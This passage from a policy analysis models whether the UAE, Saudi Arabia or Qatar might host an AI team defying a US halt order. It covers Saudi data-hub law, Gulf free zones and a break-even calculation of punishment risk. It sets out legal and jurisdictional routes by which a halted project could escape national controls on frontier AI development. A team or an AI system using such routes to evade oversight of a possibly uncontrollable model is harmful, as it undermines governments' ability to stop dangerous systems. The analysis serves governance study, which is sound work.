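| Extended | An operator and its subscribers, under a similar agreement | The law of the foreign country that signed | The halt would apply if that country was the United States |
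| Virtual | Customers of an approved provider in Saudi Arabia; no agreement between governments is necessarily required | The law of an approved country where the customer is domiciled or incorporated | The halt would apply to a company under US law |

If a company incorporated in Delaware rented space in a virtual hub under US law, American courts and authorities would have exclusive jurisdiction over the software and data it kept there, and Meenagh and colleagues note that Saudi courts could assist them. The company would therefore still be subject to a US halt order after moving its model to Riyadh.

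It could try to avoid this by becoming a company of a third country that had ordered no halt. Many countries would qualify if Washington had acted alone, but far fewer if American allies had joined. Saudi Arabia would have to approve the choice. An extended hub would also require the foreign government to guarantee that the operator obeyed the relevant laws. That government would become a second host that Washington could pressure.

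Even if foreign law applied inside the building, US export rules would still apply to the chips, and US sanctions could still apply to American staff. The project would gain only a legal argument that it could make in a Saudi court.

The Saudi government could also change its mind. The virtual-hub rules would let it act if it reasonably considered that hosting a customer's content might be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". Washington would presumably say that hosting a halted model was such an act. The Saudi Council of Ministers could also end any hub arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. Legal protections would then continue for a transitional period, which is 120 days for a virtual hub, according to Al Tamimi & Company (2025), another law firm. A 100-day training run would fit into that period, but the period is meant for moving data elsewhere, and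 the government could still stop the run by using its power over harmful content or cutting off the electricity.

In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that analysts and industry insiders expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips. Putting a data centre under American law could reassure the US government about what happened inside it, but a project fleeing American law would want a data centre outside its reach.

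The Hub Law does not appear to be in force. Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026) described it as "not yet enacted" in January. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) described it as still under review in June, though this is a blog and so a weak source. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists nine policies and consultations that Saudi regulators issued between March and July, but not the Hub Law. There is no known report of its enactment since then.

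G42 already sells its version, called "digital embassies", which also depends on agreements between governments, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تمكن السيادة الرقمية العالمية بإطلاق «السفارات الرقمية» و«غرين شيلد»*. Core42 runs the technical side on computing sites in North America, Europe and the UAE, with support from Microsoft. A halted team would gain little from a service that needs a sponsoring government and involves an American company.

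Registering as an ordinary company in one of the Gulf's financial free zones would be simpler. Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security* (2025) notes that English common law prevails in the main zones of Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha. English courts generally refuse to enforce another state's penal or regulatory orders, so a judge there would probably not enforce a US halt. But the team's former employer could sue there over stolen model weights. Foreign companies choose these zones because they trust the courts, so a ruler who interfered to protect the team would damage a reputation he values.

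### A simple model of the choice

A simple sum can describe the host's decision. Let *B* be the project's value to the host and *q* the chance that Washington both finds out and punishes. If Washington does both, the host loses a share *d* of that value because chip deliveries stop, and suffers other losses, *L*, such as weaker defences, frozen finance or lost American tenants.

If Washington does not punish, the host keeps *B*. If it does, the host keeps *B*(1 − *d*) and loses *L*. Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the expected result:

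(1 − *q*) × *B* + *q* × [*B*(1 − *d*) − *L*] = *B*(1 − *qd*) − *qL*

Sheltering is better than refusing for nothing if *B*(1 − *qd*) is greater than *qL*. The two are equal when

*q* = *B* ÷ (*dB* + *L*)

The break-even chance is the probability of punishment above which a ruler should refuse the project. Suppose the project is worth 100, a chip cutoff would destroy 60% of that value, and the other losses would be 300. The break-even chance is then 100 ÷ (60 + 300), or about 28%. These numbers are illustrative, and no Gulf or American official is known to have published any like them.

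The result depends mainly on how the project's value compares with *L*, the host's losses of other benefits from Washington. The break-even chance is 28% when *L* is 300, but it rises to 63% if *L* is 100 and falls to 15% if *L* is 600. Doubling the project's value to 200 raises it from 28% to 48%. The chip cutoff matters much less. The break-even chance would be 33% if the cutoff did the project no harm and 25% if it destroyed the project completely. This fits the earlier finding that a cutoff would come too late to stop a first training run.

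As with lock-in, a larger possible loss can come with a smaller chance of punishment. If Washington doubled the threatened losses to 600 but the ruler thought the chance it would act was 30% instead of 60%, the expected result of sheltering would rise from −116 to −98, so the bigger threat would deter him slightly less.

A reward changes the sum more than a threat of the same size. If Washington offers a reward worth *R* for refusing, the break-even chance becomes (*B* − *R*) ÷ (*dB* + *L*). A reward of 30 lowers it from 28% to 19%. To do the same with threats alone, Washington would have to raise the other losses from 300 to about 454. The comparison assumes the ruler trusts Washington to pay.

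We can use the same sum to compare the forms of shelter. The inputs below are guesses for a state like the UAE facing a US order against one company.

| Form | Value *B* | Chance of punishment *q* | Other losses *L* | Share lost to chip cutoff *d* | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting with Washington's consent | 40 | 0% | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Refusal in exchange for a reward | 30 | 0% | 0 | 0 | +30 |
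| Residence without computing power | 15 | 20% | 20 | 0 | +11 |
| Hiring the team into a state company | 60 | 30% | 200 | 0.6 | −11 |
| Project inside a government agency | 70 | 25% | 350 | 0.6 | −28 |
| Open hosting | 100 | 60% | 300 | 0.6 | −116 |

Open hosting scores lowest by a wide margin, and only large changes in the inputs would alter that. The result for hiring is much less certain. If the chance of punishment were 20% instead of 30%, hiring would score +13, slightly ahead of residence. A ruler who trusted his ability to keep the hiring secret could easily persuade himself that the chance was only 20%. Consent and reward score best here, but he can have them only if Washington offers them.

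### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is the ruler's own survival. The sum counts a loss of 300 as three times as bad as a loss of 100, but a ruler who lost his throne would lose everything. Suppose he values staying in power at 10,000, and American punishment would bring a 2% chance of his fall. That adds 200 to the expected losses and lowers the break-even chance from 28% to 18%. But if he came to believe he needed his own frontier model to survive, against Iran for example, he might accept almost any punishment.

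The model also leaves out the danger of the project itself. Washington might have halted the AI system because it helped people make biological weapons or because its developers could not control it. The host would then take on the risk of an accident in its own capital. Its ruler would struggle to judge that risk, because most of the people able to explain it to him would be those who had chosen to defy the halt.

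Timing also matters, because the team might produce something valuable within a hundred days, while the worst penalties could take months to have an effect. An impatient ruler would give the gains more weight than the losses. Punishment is also rarely all or nothing. Washington could start by delaying a missile shipment and see whether the ruler backed down. If he could send the team away at that stage and keep what it had taught his engineers, sheltering it would look less dangerous than it does in the model.

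Rivalry among the three states could change the result as much as any of these. Each is building its own AI infrastructure, although Yasir Atalan of the think tank CSIS told EnterpriseAM that they would need to treat their investments as "a shared regional project". Saudi Arabia and the UAE cut ties and transport links with Qatar from 2017 to 2021. In 2021 Saudi Arabia also announced that from 2024 its government would stop giving contracts to foreign companies with regional headquarters elsewhere in the Middle East, which mostly meant Dubai.

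A halted team could exploit this by asking all three for offers. Refusing would then harm a state, because the team might make a neighbour the region's leading AI power. If that harm is *C*, the break-even chance becomes (*B* + *C*) ÷ (*dB* + *L*). With *C* at 50, it rises from 28% to 42%.

But rivals also watch each other. If Riyadh turned the team down and then learned that Abu Dhabi had accepted it, Saudi officials would have good reason to tell Washington and ask for credit, which would make discovery more likely. Washington could encourage such reports by promising a reward to any state that came forward before American intelligence found the project.

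The three states would be safest if they defied Washington together. If a broad pause left several teams looking for homes, each state might take one. Washington could hardly withhold interceptors from all three while it needed their bases for the blockade of Iran. But each ruler would have to trust the others not to report him first, and their history makes such trust unlikely.

### The three states under each kind of halt

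The next table applies the break-even sum to open hosting in each state. For an order against one company, it sets the project's value at 100 for the UAE, 70 for Saudi Arabia and 40 for Qatar, because the UAE has the most local engineers and machines to combine with the team and Qatar has the fewest. The other losses are 300 for the UAE and Qatar and 250 for Saudi Arabia, whose chip privileges are worth less. A chip cutoff takes 60% of the project's value in the UAE, 70% in Saudi Arabia and 80% in Qatar, because a state with fewer installed machines relies more on future deliveries.

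The second column shows how each kind of halt changes these values, and the third gives a rough guess at the chance of punishment.

| Kind of halt | Change in *B* and *L* | Guess at *q* | Break-even: UAE | Break-even: Saudi Arabia | Break-even: Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order against one company | None | 60% | 28% | 23% | 12% |
| US pause for all its companies | *B* × 1.5 | 50% | 38% | 32% | 17% |
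| The same pause, joined by US allies | *B* × 1.5, *L* × 2 | 70% | 22% | 18% | 9% |
| The same pause, joined by allies and China | *B* × 3, *L* × 3 | 90% | 28% | 23% | 12% |

A pause for all American companies makes the project more valuable, since the Gulf could no longer buy newer models from the team's competitors. It may also make punishment a little less likely, because American opponents of the pause would argue for leniency. If allies join the pause, the host can no longer turn to them to replace American goods and money. If China joins too, the project could become the most advanced in the world, but Washington and Beijing would both want to stop it. On these numbers, open hosting is not worth the risk in any of these cases, because the guessed chance of punishment is above the break-even chance.

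Of the three states, the UAE comes closest to sheltering a project, during a pause that Washington imposes alone. Open hosting there would be worthwhile only if the chance of punishment fell from 50% to 38%. Quiet hiring might be worthwhile even without that fall. If the pause raised the value of hiring the team from 60 to 90 and left the other inputs unchanged, the expected result would be +14. That is less than the reward of 30 in the table of forms, but if Washington offered Abu Dhabi no reward, quiet hiring by a state company would be the most likely form of shelter in any of the three states.

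BIS's decision on G42 in April could change this result more than any other known event. If BIS let G42's status lapse, the UAE would already have suffered part of the punishment and would have less left to lose. If its other losses fell from 300 to 150, the break-even chance for a one-company order would rise from 28% to 48%. A short renewal would keep the threat in place. If G42 became American, the UAE's best host would have to obey the halt, so the project would be worth less to the UAE. Peace with Iran would reduce the UAE's need for American interceptors, but Washington would also need Emirati airfields less and could punish the UAE more freely.

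Saudi Arabia's result depends more on its security and computing power. A truce with the Houthis might reduce the other losses from 250 to 150, which would raise the break-even chance for a one-company order from 23% to 35%. If Humain instead had enough computing power to make the project worth 100, the break-even chance would rise from 23% to 31%. The kingdom would have more to lose if it gained a permanent chip status like the UAE's or received the F-35s that Washington proposed selling it in September. Oil could lower the chance of punishment, particularly if American petrol prices were already high. For now, the kingdom's best choice is probably to refuse the team and ask for the chip status that the UAE already has.

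Qatar has the weakest case for defiance under every kind of halt. Until Qai's new chips arrive, the country has little to offer a team that wants to train a frontier model. Ooredoo, the national telecoms company, planned in 2024 to build 120 megawatts of data centres over five years, according to Crowell & Moring. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, that could power 40,000 advanced chips if Ooredoo used all of it for AI. Even if Qai's chips doubled the project's value to 80, the break-even chance for a one-company order would be only 22%.

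Qatar would be a natural place for hosting with US consent, because Washington has often used it to deal with people it did not want to meet at home. Qatar's answer would change at once if Washington asked it to take in a supervised team, or if the US made a lasting withdrawal from Al Udeid, which would leave the emir with much less protection to lose. Neither appears to be under discussion.
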